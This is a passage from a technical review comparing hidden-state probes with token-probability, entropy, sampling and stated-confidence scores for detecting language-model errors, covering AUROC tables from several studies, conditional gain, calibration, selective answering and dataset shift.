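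Some of the uncertainty scores in the comparison use logits, the raw numbers that a model computes for every possible token before it converts them into probabilities. The lowest logit in an answer is a relative of the least likely token's probability. The table gives the AUROC of each detector:

| Detector | Mistral, TriviaQA | Mistral, Winobias | Mistral, arithmetic | Llama, TriviaQA | Llama, Winobias | Llama, arithmetic |
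|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean logit, whole response | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Mean logit, exact answer | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Lowest logit, whole response | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Lowest logit, exact answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| P(True), whole response | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| P(True), exact answer | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
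| Probe, end of question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Probe, last token | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Probe, exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The probe at the exact answer has the highest AUROC in every column. On TriviaQA, it leads the best uncertainty score by 0.10 for Mistral and 0.04 for Llama. On arithmetic, the leads are 0.21 and 0.06, and on Winobias they are 0.33 and 0.30.

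The choice of tokens affects the comparison as much as the type of detector does. For Mistral on TriviaQA, the probe's AUROC is 0.10 higher than the lowest logit's when both use the exact answer. A probe at the last token has an AUROC of 0.71, below the 0.75 of the lowest logit at the exact answer. If the probe uses the exact answer but the lowest logit is taken over the whole response, the probe's lead is 0.22. Restricting the logits to the answer probably helps because it excludes harmless but unlikely wording elsewhere in the response.

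### Results on all ten datasets

The full results contain 14 uncertainty scores, including versions based on probabilities instead of logits. For the base models on TriviaQA, the lowest probability at the exact answer predicts errors better than the lowest logit, and about as well as the probe. For Mistral-7B, the AUROC is 0.80 for the lowest logit, 0.85 for the lowest probability and 0.84 for the probe. For Llama-3-8B, the figures are 0.76, 0.82 and 0.82. A logit is a token's raw score and doesn't take the scores of the alternatives into account, which may explain why probabilities work better here. Using probabilities doesn't give the same improvement for the tuned models on TriviaQA.

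Each cell in the next table gives the AUROC of the best of the 14 scores, followed by the AUROC of the probe at the last exact answer token.

| Dataset | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.85 / 0.84 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.82 / 0.82 | 0.79 / 0.83 |
| HotpotQA (facts in several steps) | 0.78 / 0.80 | 0.77 / 0.85 | 0.76 / 0.81 | 0.76 / 0.83 |
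| Movies (who played a role) | 0.74 / 0.78 | 0.74 / 0.81 | 0.74 / 0.80 | 0.77 / 0.85 |
| HotpotQA with documents | 0.66 / 0.74 | 0.68 / 0.75 | 0.68 / 0.77 | 0.67 / 0.76 |
| Natural Questions with documents | 0.72 / 0.81 | 0.71 / 0.86 | 0.69 / 0.75 | 0.71 / 0.78 |
| IMDB (tone of film reviews) | 0.88 / 0.95 | 0.87 / 0.97 | 0.88 / 0.97 | 0.88 / 0.96 |
| Winogrande (common sense) | 0.61 / 0.69 | 0.61 / 0.84 | 0.64 / 0.65 | 0.60 / 0.78 |
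| Arithmetic | 0.84 / 0.96 | 0.75 / 0.92 | 0.78 / 0.96 | 0.89 / 0.95 |
| MNLI (does one sentence imply another) | 0.93 / 0.84 | 0.65 / 0.93 | 0.62 / 0.94 | 0.59 / 0.91 |
| Winobias | 0.58 / 0.89 | 0.59 / 0.92 | 0.53 / 0.91 | 0.65 / 0.93 |

The probe beats the best of the 14 scores in 37 of the 40 tests, with a median lead of 0.08. This slightly understates its advantage, because nobody would know in advance which score would do best on a dataset.

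The leads are smallest for factual questions without documents, where they average 0.05. Models often produce many different answers when they lack a fact, so token probabilities already contain much of the signal. On Winobias and MNLI, by contrast, most uncertainty scores are close to chance. Orgad and colleagues note that models tend to follow gender stereotypes in Winobias sentences. A model that does so may give a wrong answer as high a probability as a right one, and a probe trained on labelled examples could learn to recognise sentences where this happens. The probe's AUROC of at least 0.80 at the end of the question, before either tuned model has written anything, suggests that it does.

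One result in the table looks suspicious. For the base Mistral model on MNLI, the mean logit at the exact answer has an AUROC of 0.93 and beats the probe. But the mean probability of the same tokens has an AUROC of 0.02, which means it ranks almost every pair of right and wrong answers the wrong way round. Such closely related measures should not give opposite results. The model may have been right mostly when it used a particular label word, or there may be an error in the calculation. Either way, the 0.93 is weak evidence that logits can detect errors in general.

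### Sampling and stated confidence

Orgad and colleagues did not test token entropy, stated confidence or any score that needs several samples. In *Factual Confidence of LLMs*, Mahaut, Aina and colleagues (2024) compared probes with a different set of scores on eight open models from the Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 46.7 billion parameters. They concluded that trained probes gave the most reliable estimates, and that stated confidence and agreement between samples were viable alternatives for models tuned to follow instructions.

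Their first test used statements about facts from Wikipedia. They made false statements by replacing part of a true one with something of the same type, so "Victor Hugo was born in France" became "Victor Hugo was born in China". They trained the probe, a small three-layer neural network like Azaria and Mitchell's, on about 54,000 statements. They compared it with the average log-probability of the statement's tokens, the model's stated confidence, and the probability of "Yes" when they asked the model whether the statement was true.

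The second test used PopQA, a set of short questions about people, places and other entities. The probe predicted from the question whether the model would answer correctly. For this test, Mahaut and colleagues added a sampling score. They drew ten answers to each question at a temperature of 1, used an entailment model to compare every pair, and averaged the agreement.

The second test does not compare the probe with answer perplexity, which other studies report. Its token-probability score is the average log-probability of the question's tokens, so it measures how unusual the question is for the model. This may be related to the question's difficulty, but a probe that beats this score may not beat answer perplexity. The study also leaves out semantic entropy, although its sampling score uses a similar idea.

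The figures are not comparable with those of Orgad and colleagues either, because Mahaut and colleagues measured the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged cases that belong to the target class, and recall is the share of the target class that is flagged. Random scores give an area equal to the proportion of cases in that class, whereas their AUROC is always 0.5. On PopQA, the target class was correct answers, and the models answered only about 11% to 27% of the questions correctly, so an area of 0.5 would be far better than chance.

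Mahaut and colleagues also reworded and translated the statements and questions. The models' estimated confidence often changed even though the meaning stayed the same, so a good result on one wording may overstate how well a detector measures whether a model knows the fact.

### Misconceptions and ordinary questions

Cho and colleagues included semantic entropy. They trained probes for 11 models of 124 million to 14 billion parameters on TruthfulQA and found AUROCs between 0.80 and 0.97. For four of these models, they also report the results of uncertainty scores:

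| Model | P(True) | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2-Medium | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.94 |

On TruthfulQA, the probe beats every uncertainty score by at least 0.24. These leads are much larger than those on factual questions in Orgad and colleagues' study, largely because TruthfulQA targets misconceptions.

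When Cho and colleagues tested P(True) on three more ordinary datasets, the lead almost disappeared. They used Qwen2-7B and the detector based on two averages, which had matched logistic regression to within 0.02 across nine models:

| Dataset | P(True) | Two-average detector |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.477 | 0.929 |
| SciQ (school science) | 0.952 | 0.967 |
| FEVER (checking claims) | 0.931 | 0.963 |
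| CommonsenseQA | 0.925 | 0.914 |

P(True) needed no labels and still came within about 0.03 AUROC of the trained detector on all three ordinary datasets. The detector also had a small additional advantage, because the researchers used the number of dimensions that worked best on each dataset. For Qwen2-7B on TruthfulQA, the AUROC of P(True) is 0.64 in one table and 0.477 in the other, which shows how much the details of a test can affect this score. Both figures are far below the detector's.

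The comparison with semantic entropy is less informative than it looks. Each TruthfulQA question appears with both right and wrong answers, and Cho and colleagues labelled those answers, not answers the model generated. Semantic entropy normally depends only on the question, so it would have the same value for a right and a wrong answer and could not separate them, however well it predicts the model's own mistakes. In their test, though, average semantic entropy was 0.060 for right answers and 0.115 for wrong ones, so the supplied answer presumably affected the samples. They also drew only five samples per prompt, half as many as Farquhar and colleagues.

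#### The model's own answers

Detecting errors in supplied answers is a different task from detecting them in normal use, when the model gives its own answers. Cho and colleagues compared the two on CommonsenseQA, where the model picks a letter and scoring is exact. For Qwen2-7B, the two-average detector had an AUROC of 0.957 on supplied answers and 0.688 on the model's own answers.

Some of this drop is expected, because a supplied wrong answer may be one the model would never choose, while its own wrong answers are the ones it ranked as most plausible. Kadavath and colleagues observed something similar about P(True) and models' own samples. The detector was also trained on supplied answers, so a probe trained on the model's own answers might do better. Orgad and colleagues trained theirs that way and reached AUROCs above 0.9 on several datasets. The models in that study wrote their responses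 freely, although Cho and colleagues describe it as a study with supplied answers.

There is no figure for P(True) on the model's own CommonsenseQA answers, so it is unclear how the comparison would change. Cho and colleagues also had Qwen2-7B write free answers to 300 TruthfulQA questions, but they did not report an AUROC because their two automatic marking methods often disagreed.

#### Changing the hidden states

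Cho and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the information that a probe finds. They added a multiple of the probe's weight vector to Qwen2-7B's hidden states while it answered 617 TruthfulQA questions outside the probe's training data. The error rate was 56% without any change, 61% when they pushed the hidden states toward "wrong", and 52% when they pushed them toward "right". Pushing in a random direction had almost no effect. Five other models showed the same pattern, with effects of 3 to 10 percentage points.

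This is evidence that the direction the probe found affects what the model writes. But the effect is modest, and some of it could reflect wording instead of accuracy, because the researchers graded each answer by whether it shared more words with the right reference answers or the wrong ones.

### Missing scores and unequal training

Each study leaves out scores that could have narrowed the probe's lead:

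| Type of score | Orgad and colleagues | Mahaut and colleagues | Cho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities of the answer | Yes | Only for supplied statements | Listed, but no result |
| P(True) or a similar prompt | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Token entropy | No | No | Yes |
| Several samples | No | Agreement between answers | Semantic entropy |
| Stated confidence | No | Yes | Listed, but no result |

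The lack of token probabilities matters most for Cho and colleagues' results, because the lowest token probability within the exact answer was the only score that equalled or beat the probe on TriviaQA in Orgad and colleagues' tests. Orgad and colleagues' results on factual questions are the most affected by the lack of sampling scores, because the probe's leads there were already small and disagreement between sampled answers is often a sign of error.

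The models are also smaller than those most people use. The largest, Mixtral in Mahaut and colleagues' study, has 46.7 billion parameters. Cho and colleagues trained a probe on a 14-billion-parameter model but report uncertainty scores only for models of up to seven billion. Farquhar and colleagues found that P(True) improved with model size, so the probes' leads could be smaller for larger models.

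In all three studies, the probes were trained on labelled examples from the same dataset they were tested on, while the uncertainty scores had no training. Some of the probes' lead could therefore come from the labels, and a fair test has to train the uncertainty scores on the same examples.

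## What do hidden states add once the output signals are combined?

Training a classifier on a single uncertainty score with labelled answers does not normally improve on the score's own AUROC. Logistic regression on perplexity, for example, converts each perplexity into an estimated risk of error but leaves the answers in the same order, as long as higher perplexity gives higher risk. Labels are more useful when there are several scores, because a classifier can learn how much weight to give each one.

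Suppose two signals score two wrong answers (0.9, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.9), and two right answers (0.4, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.4). Each signal alone ranks the wrong answer above the right one in three of the four pairs, so its AUROC is 0.75. The sum of the two scores is 1.2 for both wrong answers and 0.6 for both right ones, so its AUROC is 1.

A probe that beats each uncertainty score individually could still do worse than a classifier that combines the scores. A more demanding test is to combine the output signals in one classifier first, then measure how much adding hidden states improves it.

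### An early version of the test

In *Uncertainty Estimation and Quantification for LLMs*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) trained two random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. One used features computed from token probabilities and entropies, and the other also used hidden states. They tested three open models on trivia, questions about a supplied passage (CoQA), translation (WMT-14) and multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects (MMLU). Each cell gives the AUROC of the best single score, the random forest without hidden states, and the random forest with them.

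| Dataset | Gemma-7B | LLaMA2-7B | LLaMA3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.862 / 0.866 / 0.882 | 0.773 / 0.811 / 0.897 | 0.853 / 0.861 / 0.874 |
| CoQA | 0.725 / 0.737 / 0.762 | 0.603 / 0.667 / 0.807 | 0.716 / 0.737 / 0.769 |
| WMT-14 | 0.811 / 0.829 / 0.855 | 0.712 / 0.724 / 0.779 | 0.729 / 0.724 / 0.745 |
| MMLU | 0.742 / 0.776 / 0.833 | 0.698 / 0.698 / 0.719 | 0.791 / 0.793 / 0.830 |

The combined output signals beat the best single score in 10 of the 12 tests, but the median improvement in AUROC was only 0.012. Adding hidden states to the combination raised AUROC in all 12 tests, by a median of 0.029. However, the combination did not include semantic entropy or stated confidence, and some of this gain might have disappeared if it had.

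The largest gains were for LLaMA2-7B on CoQA and TriviaQA, but they may not depend on LLaMA2's own hidden states. Liu and colleagues also ran Gemma-7B on LLaMA2's questions and answers and trained a detector on Gemma's hidden states and token probabilities. The detector's AUROC was 0.925 on TriviaQA and 0.848 on CoQA, higher than with LLaMA2's hidden states, possibly because Gemma could answer more of the questions correctly. The method also works for a closed model, because only the model that processes the answers has to be open.

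### Why hidden states can add anything

A model computes its next-token probabilities from the last layer's hidden state with a fixed formula, so that hidden state contains all the information in the probabilities. Anyone with the model's weights could recompute the hidden states from the prompt and the answer, so in principle the hidden states would give them no information beyond the text. The practical value of hidden states depends on how much a simple classifier can extract from them with a limited number of labels.

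Liu and colleagues argue that hidden states might help such a classifier because language models are trained to predict the next token, so their output probabilities can leave out information about correctness that the hidden states still contain. If a model were instead trained perfectly to estimate the probability that an answer is right, that probability would already contain everything in the input that helps predict correctness, and hidden states would add nothing. This theoretical argument shows that a gain is possible but gives no estimate of its size.

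*Conditional probing* (2021) gives a formal measure of what a limited reader gains. Let $Y$ be the label, $B$ the baseline information and $h$ the hidden state, and let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of classifiers the reader may use, such as all logistic regressions. $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B)$ is the lowest average prediction loss that any classifier in the set can achieve from $B$, where the loss for each answer is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true label. The usable information that $h$ adds is the reduction in this loss:

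$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to Y \mid B) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B, h)$$

Both classifiers use $B$, so information in $h$ that $B$ already contains does not count as a gain. The more common practice is to subtract the baseline's performance from that of the probe alone, which gives a negative difference when the probe is weaker, even if it catches errors that the baseline misses.

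### How Li, Ma and Wang measure the gain

Conditional gain applies the same idea to AUROC. Li, Ma and Wang define it as

$$\Delta_H = \text{AUROC}(S^* + H) - \text{AUROC}(S^*)$$

where $S^*$ is a detector that combines the output signals and $S^* + H$ is the same detector with a hidden-state score added. They measured it for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two cybersecurity tasks. In the recall task, described earlier, the model writes the identifier of an attack technique or a software weakness, and an answer is wrong if the identifier does not exist. The other task uses multiple-choice questions from a dataset called CyberMetric.

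The baseline has five blocks of information. The table also gives the AUROC of a classifier that uses only that block, for Qwen:

| Block | Recall | AUROC | Multiple choice | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Identifiers the model wrote | 0.983 | Chosen letter | 0.488 |
| Form | Length, layout, number and position of identifiers | 0.666 | Length of the options, words they share | 0.533 |
| Text | Full response | 0.929 | Text of the chosen option | 0.530 |
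| Generation signals | Token probabilities, entropy, agreement between samples, stated confidence | 0.802 | Probabilities and entropy of the four letters, agreement between samples | 0.826 |
| Prompt | Prompt text and type of task | 0.646 | Question and all four options | 0.578 |

The classifiers represent the text in these blocks by the frequencies of its words and short character sequences, with more weight on rare ones. The probe uses one hidden state per answer, from a layer 70% of the way through the model. This is the hidden state at the answer letter for multiple choice, and the average over the identifiers' tokens for recall.

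#### Two-level stacking

The blocks are very different in size. The text of a response can give up to 100,000 features, whereas the generation signals for multiple choice are six numbers. Li and colleagues therefore use stacking, which trains a classifier for each block and then another classifier to combine their scores:

1. They divide the answers into five parts, or folds, and keep one for testing.
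2. They divide the remaining answers into three parts. For each block, they train a logistic regression on two of the parts and use it to score the third, until every training answer has a score from a classifier that was not trained on it.
3. They train a second-level logistic regression on these scores to predict whether each answer is wrong. For $S^*$ it has five scores per answer, and for $S^* + H$ it also has the probe's score.
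4. They retrain the classifier for each block on all the training answers, score the test answers and combine the scores with the second-level weights.

They repeat this until each fold has served as the test set, and then run the whole procedure twice more with different divisions.

It is important to score answers outside a classifier's training set because a classifier with thousands of features can fit its training examples almost perfectly. A second-level classifier trained on the scores for those examples would give that block of features too much weight.

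The recall task has up to six responses per prompt, so Li and colleagues keep all responses to a prompt in the same fold.

#### Confidence intervals

Li and colleagues estimate the uncertainty of each gain with a bootstrap. They draw prompts or questions at random from the test results, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the original data, and compute the difference between the two detectors on that sample. They repeat this 20,000 times and take the middle 95% of the differences as the interval. Comparing both detectors on the same sample makes the interval narrower than it would be with a separate sample for each. They do not retrain the detectors for each sample, so the interval leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of training data.

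### The four results

Hidden states improve the combined detector in all four tests, but by very different amounts:

| Model and task | Output signals | Probe alone | Both | Conditional gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, recall | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 | 0.0006 to 0.0028 |
| Llama, recall | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 | 0.0014 to 0.0075 |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 | 0.0189 to 0.0389 |
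| Llama, multiple choice | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 | 0.0447 to 0.0751 |

In the recall task, the probe does better on its own than in multiple choice but adds much less to the output signals. For Qwen, the output signals already rank 98.9% of the pairs of right and wrong answers correctly, so adding the probe could raise the AUROC by at most 0.0111. The probe ranks 94.4% of pairs correctly, but the output signals also rank nearly all of those correctly (at least 93.3% of all pairs).

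Dividing each gain by the baseline's distance from 1 makes the tasks easier to compare. Adding hidden states closes 14% of that distance in both recall tests. On multiple choice, it closes 16% for Qwen and 24% for Llama. Much of the difference between the gains of 0.0016 and 0.0289 therefore comes from how far each baseline was from 1. The percentages are rough, and the interval for Qwen's recall result corresponds to a range of 5% to 25%.

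#### Why the recall baseline is so strong

Most of the recall baseline's AUROC comes from the identifiers themselves. Qwen's 8,664 responses contain only 870 distinct identifiers, and the same ones can appear in both the training and test sets. A classifier could do well by memorizing which identifiers are invented, but this would not work for an invented identifier that was absent from the training set.

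Li and colleagues tried to test for this by keeping each identifier in one fold, but they couldn't, because linking all responses that share a prompt or an identifier put 99.2% of them into one group. Instead, they divided the identifiers into five sets and tested each set with a detector trained on the others. The baseline's AUROC was only 0.809, and hidden states added 0.0285, about as much as in multiple choice. This task is somewhat different, because the labels and hidden states cover only the identifiers in one set at a time, and Li and colleagues do not present the result as an estimate for unseen identifiers. But it suggests that the gain of 0.0016 is specific to a test in which the answers repeat.

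A better probe did not change the main recall result much. Li and colleagues rewrote each identifier as a statement that it exists in the catalogue, and trained a probe on the hidden states for these statements. The AUROC of the probe alone rose from 0.944 to 0.978, but its conditional gain rose only from 0.0016 to 0.0043. More than 93% of the test statements appeared word for word in the training set, so the better probe may have relied on memorised identifiers too.

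### How the baseline changes the gain

The original multiple-choice baseline for Llama included the text of the chosen option but not the explanation Llama usually wrote with it. Llama's median response was 886 characters long. When Li and colleagues added the full response to the baseline, its AUROC rose from 0.7465 to 0.7689, while the detector with hidden states barely improved, from 0.8061 to 0.8075. The conditional gain fell from 0.0596 to 0.0387 (interval 0.0264 to 0.0515), so about a third of the apparent contribution of hidden states could be obtained from the text of the explanation. For Qwen, whose median response was a single letter, the gain hardly changed, from 0.0289 to 0.0277.

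Word frequencies can reveal hedging in an explanation, but not whether its argument makes sense. A language model that read the full response might extract more information, which could further reduce the gain from hidden states.

Removing information from the baseline has the opposite effect. Without the generation signals, the multiple-choice results change as follows:

| Model | Signals | Output signals | Both | Conditional gain |
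|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | All five blocks | 0.8198 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 |
| Qwen | No generation signals | 0.5684 | 0.8251 | 0.2567 |
| Llama | All five blocks | 0.7465 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 |
| Llama | No generation signals | 0.5595 | 0.7816 | 0.2221 |

Qwen's conditional gain becomes almost nine times as large, although the detector that combines the baseline with hidden states gets worse. The remaining baseline is barely better than chance, so nearly all the useful information comes from the hidden states. The combined detector even does slightly worse than the probe alone, which has an AUROC of 0.8292. A large conditional gain can therefore result from a poor baseline, and it is hard to interpret without the AUROCs of the detectors with and without hidden states.

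A combined baseline can also be worse than one of its own parts, because the second-level classifier has to estimate how much weight to give to weak blocks. Li and colleagues checked for this and allowed a loss of up to 0.02. For Qwen on multiple choice, the combination is 0.006 below the generation signals alone, which are six numbers per answer. The detector with hidden states leads those signals by 0.023, compared with 0.029 over the combination.

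The gain also depends on the choice of probe. On multiple-choice questions, replacing logistic regression with a small neural network reduced Qwen's conditional gain from 0.0289 to 0.0045, with an interval that includes zero. The network had only about 1,400 training questions in each fold, and some of its training runs did not fully converge. Boosted decision trees, which are also more flexible than logistic regression, gave a gain of 0.0228. These results suggest that logistic regression's simplicity was not the main limit on the gain.

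The evidence covers one subject area and two models of seven to eight billion parameters, both run with weights compressed to eight bits. The analysis plan was fixed in advance for Qwen but not for Llama, which had the larger gains. A numerical problem made some of Qwen's token probabilities in the recall task invalid. Repairing them raised its gain from 0.0016 to 0.0028, which does not change the conclusion. The baseline did not include semantic entropy, although agreement between samples covers part of what it measures.

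### A small test with a fitted entropy score

*Confidence Without Cause*, the study of physics shortcuts, uses a similar test to check whether an irrelevant detail in a physics problem changes the probability the model gives the correct answer. In one problem, the model has to calculate an object's kinetic energy from its mass and speed, and the text also mentions the area of the laboratory floor. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answers correctly for floor areas of 10, 20, 40 and 80 square metres, but the log-probability of the correct answer falls by 1.03 nats between the smallest area and the largest, a drop in probability of almost two thirds.

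Each family in the test consists of four versions of a problem that differ only in the irrelevant detail. A computer algebra system checked that this detail could not affect the answer. A family counts as sensitive if the log-probability of the correct answer is at least 0.5 nats lower in at least one other version than in the original. The label does not depend on whether the model was right, so a family can be sensitive even if the model answers all four versions correctly.

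The probe uses hidden states at the end of the prompt, averaged over the four versions. Its AUROC is 0.760, compared with 0.727 for a classifier fitted to next-token entropy, but 135 families are too few to confirm the difference. The researchers also chose the best of 28 layers on the same families and did not adjust for that choice.

Adding hidden states to a combination of nine other measurements, including entropy and prompt length, raised the AUROC from 0.705 to 0.772, a gain of 0.067 (interval −0.001 to 0.137). Without hidden states, the combination did worse than entropy alone, probably because 135 families are too few to fit nine weights reliably. The full detector therefore beat entropy alone by only 0.045. One of the nine measurements is the log-probability of the correct answer, which would not be available in normal use.

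#### Ranking and calibration

*Confidence Without Cause* also reports the Brier score and the expected calibration error. The latter groups predictions by their stated probability and averages the gap between that probability and the observed frequency. The last column gives the share of sensitive families that a detector misses when its threshold flags 10% of the stable ones. Lower is better for all three measures.

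| Detector | AUROC | Brier score | Calibration error | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted entropy | 0.727 | 0.214 | 0.091 | 64% |
| Nine measurements | 0.705 | 0.229 | 0.106 | 86% |
| Probe | 0.760 | 0.204 | 0.104 | 71% |
| Nine measurements and hidden states | 0.772 | 0.224 | 0.171 | 71% |

The detector with the best AUROC has the worst calibration error. The probe has the best Brier score, but entropy is slightly better calibrated and misses fewer sensitive families at this threshold. The test has 70 sensitive families, so the difference between 64% and 71% is only five families and could easily be due to chance.

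Fitting matters more for measures such as the Brier score than for AUROC. Raw entropy has no meaningful Brier score until a classifier converts it into a probability. Liu and colleagues found that detectors that ranked answers better were also better calibrated, but they had first adjusted all the scores using labelled data. Someone who needs accurate probabilities could apply the same kind of adjustment to a poorly calibrated probe.

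### Deciding whether to answer

Selective answering tests a detector's value more directly. The system answers only if the estimated risk of error is below a threshold. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) tested whether adding a correctness probe to an entropy score improves such a system.

The experiments covered four open models of three to eight billion parameters and the datasets TriviaQA, BioASQ and MedicalQA. MedicalQA contains multiple-choice medical exam questions rewritten as open ones. Each combination of model and dataset had 1,000 questions, with 70% for training, 15% for setting the threshold and 15% for testing. The probe used the hidden state at the end of the prompt, so it predicted errors before the model wrote anything. A logistic regression then combined the probe's output with one entropy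 score.

Perplexity improved most when combined with the probe. In 10 of the 12 tests, the combination had a higher AUROC than the mean log-probability, which ranks answers the same way as perplexity. On TriviaQA, the average AUROC rose from 0.65 to 0.81, but the probe alone had 0.80, so most of the improvement came from the probe itself rather than from combining it with perplexity.

Semantic entropy was a much stronger baseline. Each cell gives the AUROC of semantic entropy, the probe, and both together:

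| Model | TriviaQA | BioASQ | MedicalQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 / 0.813 / 0.863 | 0.737 / 0.669 / 0.702 | 0.688 / 0.642 / 0.666 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 / 0.888 / 0.910 | 0.717 / 0.709 / 0.722 | 0.648 / 0.671 / 0.681 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 / 0.752 / 0.785 | 0.777 / 0.746 / 0.761 | 0.701 / 0.755 / 0.789 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 / 0.750 / 0.796 | 0.811 / 0.759 / 0.791 | 0.772 / 0.569 / 0.628 |

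The combination beat semantic entropy in only five of the 12 tests, and on average it did worse on BioASQ and MedicalQA. Phillips and colleagues say it improved AUROC over entropy scores consistently across all three datasets, but their detailed results support this only for the scores that take less compute.

Some of the losses may come from how Phillips and colleagues trained the combination. Unlike Li and colleagues, they used the probe's scores on the same questions the probe was trained on. A probe with thousands of inputs and 700 training examples is more accurate on those examples than on new questions, so the combination probably relies on it too much. Ministral's result on MedicalQA fits this explanation. The combination had an AUROC of only 0.628, although semantic entropy alone had 0.772 and the probe was barely above chance. Phillips and colleagues acknowledge the problem but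 expect it to be mild because they penalized large weights.

The clearest benefit was for Qwen on TriviaQA. Many questions had a semantic entropy of zero, and some of those answers were wrong. The probe often assigned a higher risk to the wrong ones. The AUROC rose from 0.844 to 0.910.

#### Meeting an error target

A system that withholds answers usually has to keep its error rate within some limit. If the limit is 10%, it can use the calibration questions to find the loosest threshold at which no more than 10% of the answers it gives are wrong. Phillips and colleagues set thresholds this way for limits from 5% to 30% and measured the error rate each one produced on the test questions. They call the average absolute difference between the limit and the actual rate the target calibration error.

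Adding the probe to semantic entropy reduced the target calibration error in five of the 12 tests and increased it in seven. The changes did not always match those in AUROC:

| Test | AUROC, semantic entropy | AUROC, both | Target error, semantic entropy | Target error, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, TriviaQA | 0.844 | 0.910 | 0.045 | 0.077 |
| Gemma, TriviaQA | 0.752 | 0.785 | 0.215 | 0.057 |
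| Ministral, BioASQ | 0.811 | 0.791 | 0.071 | 0.061 |

The combination ranked answers better for Qwen but was further from its targets, while for Ministral it ranked them slightly worse overall but came closer. These measures can disagree because AUROC counts every pair of right and wrong answers equally, whereas a strict limit on the error rate depends on the answers that look safest. If many of those are wrong, the system can reach a low error rate only by withholding nearly all its answers. This happened with entropy scores for Ministral on BioASQ, and adding the probe let the system answer more questions at low error rates.

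These comparisons are noisy, since each test has only 150 questions and the threshold depends on another 150. MedicalQA is a particularly poor test of error targets because the models answered only 17% to 23% of its questions correctly. To keep errors below 30%, a system has to withhold most of its answers, so the measured error rate depends on the few that remain.

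## Does a probe keep its advantage on a new dataset?

A probe usually loses much of its AUROC on a dataset outside its training data, and its lead over uncertainty scores often disappears. The size of the loss depends on how the new dataset differs. In tests on medical questions, a probe's AUROC fell by about 0.03 on new topics, about 0.1 on new wording, and up to 0.2 on questions from another exam. When the task changed, for example from trivia to arithmetic, probes rarely did better than a simple score based on logits.

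Developers do not choose the questions users ask. If they have no marked answers to similar questions, they have to use the existing probe without retraining it.

### Why new data is harder for a probe

A probe learns its weights from its training examples, so they may not suit a new dataset. Perplexity and semantic entropy don't have this problem because they have no fitted weights and use the same formula on every dataset. Their AUROC still varies, because models give high probabilities to more of their mistakes on some datasets than on others. A classifier that combines several uncertainty scores does have fitted weights, so it can have the same problem as a probe.

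A simplified model shows how a probe can fail. Suppose the hidden states of wrong answers and right answers have averages a distance $d$ apart, and vary around them in every direction with a standard deviation of 1. A probe's weight vector may be at an angle $\theta$ to the line between the averages. The scores of wrong and right answers then differ by $d\cos\theta$ on average, and if the variation follows a normal distribution, the AUROC is

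$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{d\cos\theta}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With $d = 2$, a probe aligned with the line has an AUROC of 0.92. If the line on a new dataset is at 60° to the probe's weights, the AUROC falls to 0.76. At 90° it is 0.5, and at 120° it is 0.24, so the probe ranks most pairs the wrong way round.

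A new dataset can also move all the hidden states by the same amount. This adds a constant to all of a linear probe's scores before the logistic function, so the ranking and the AUROC stay the same. But the old threshold may flag nearly every answer or almost none.

A probe may have a low AUROC on a new dataset because its weights are wrong for that data or because the errors there are hard for any probe to detect. To separate these explanations, researchers can train another probe on the new dataset and compare its AUROC with the original probe's. To find out whether the original probe still has an advantage over the uncertainty scores, they also need to measure the scores' AUROC on the new dataset.

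### New wording

Mishra and colleagues tested changes in wording, topic and exam separately. They took 500 questions from MedQA, which is based on the US medical licensing exam, and paired each once with its right answer and once with a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then produced 4,000 texts by rewriting every pair in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's everyday language, an abbreviated clinical note, and colloquial internet writing.

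The probe had to predict whether the supplied answer was right. Mishra and colleagues trained it on the textbook versions of 400 questions and tested it on the other 100 in all four styles. The table gives its AUROC on textbook versions, followed by the average change for each kind of new data:

| Model | Textbook AUROC | New wording | New specialties | MedMCQA exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.733 | −0.064 | −0.053 | −0.22 |
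| Gemma-3-4B | 0.768 | −0.085 | −0.010 | −0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.795 | −0.126 | −0.016 | −0.23 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.802 | −0.104 | −0.045 | −0.20 |

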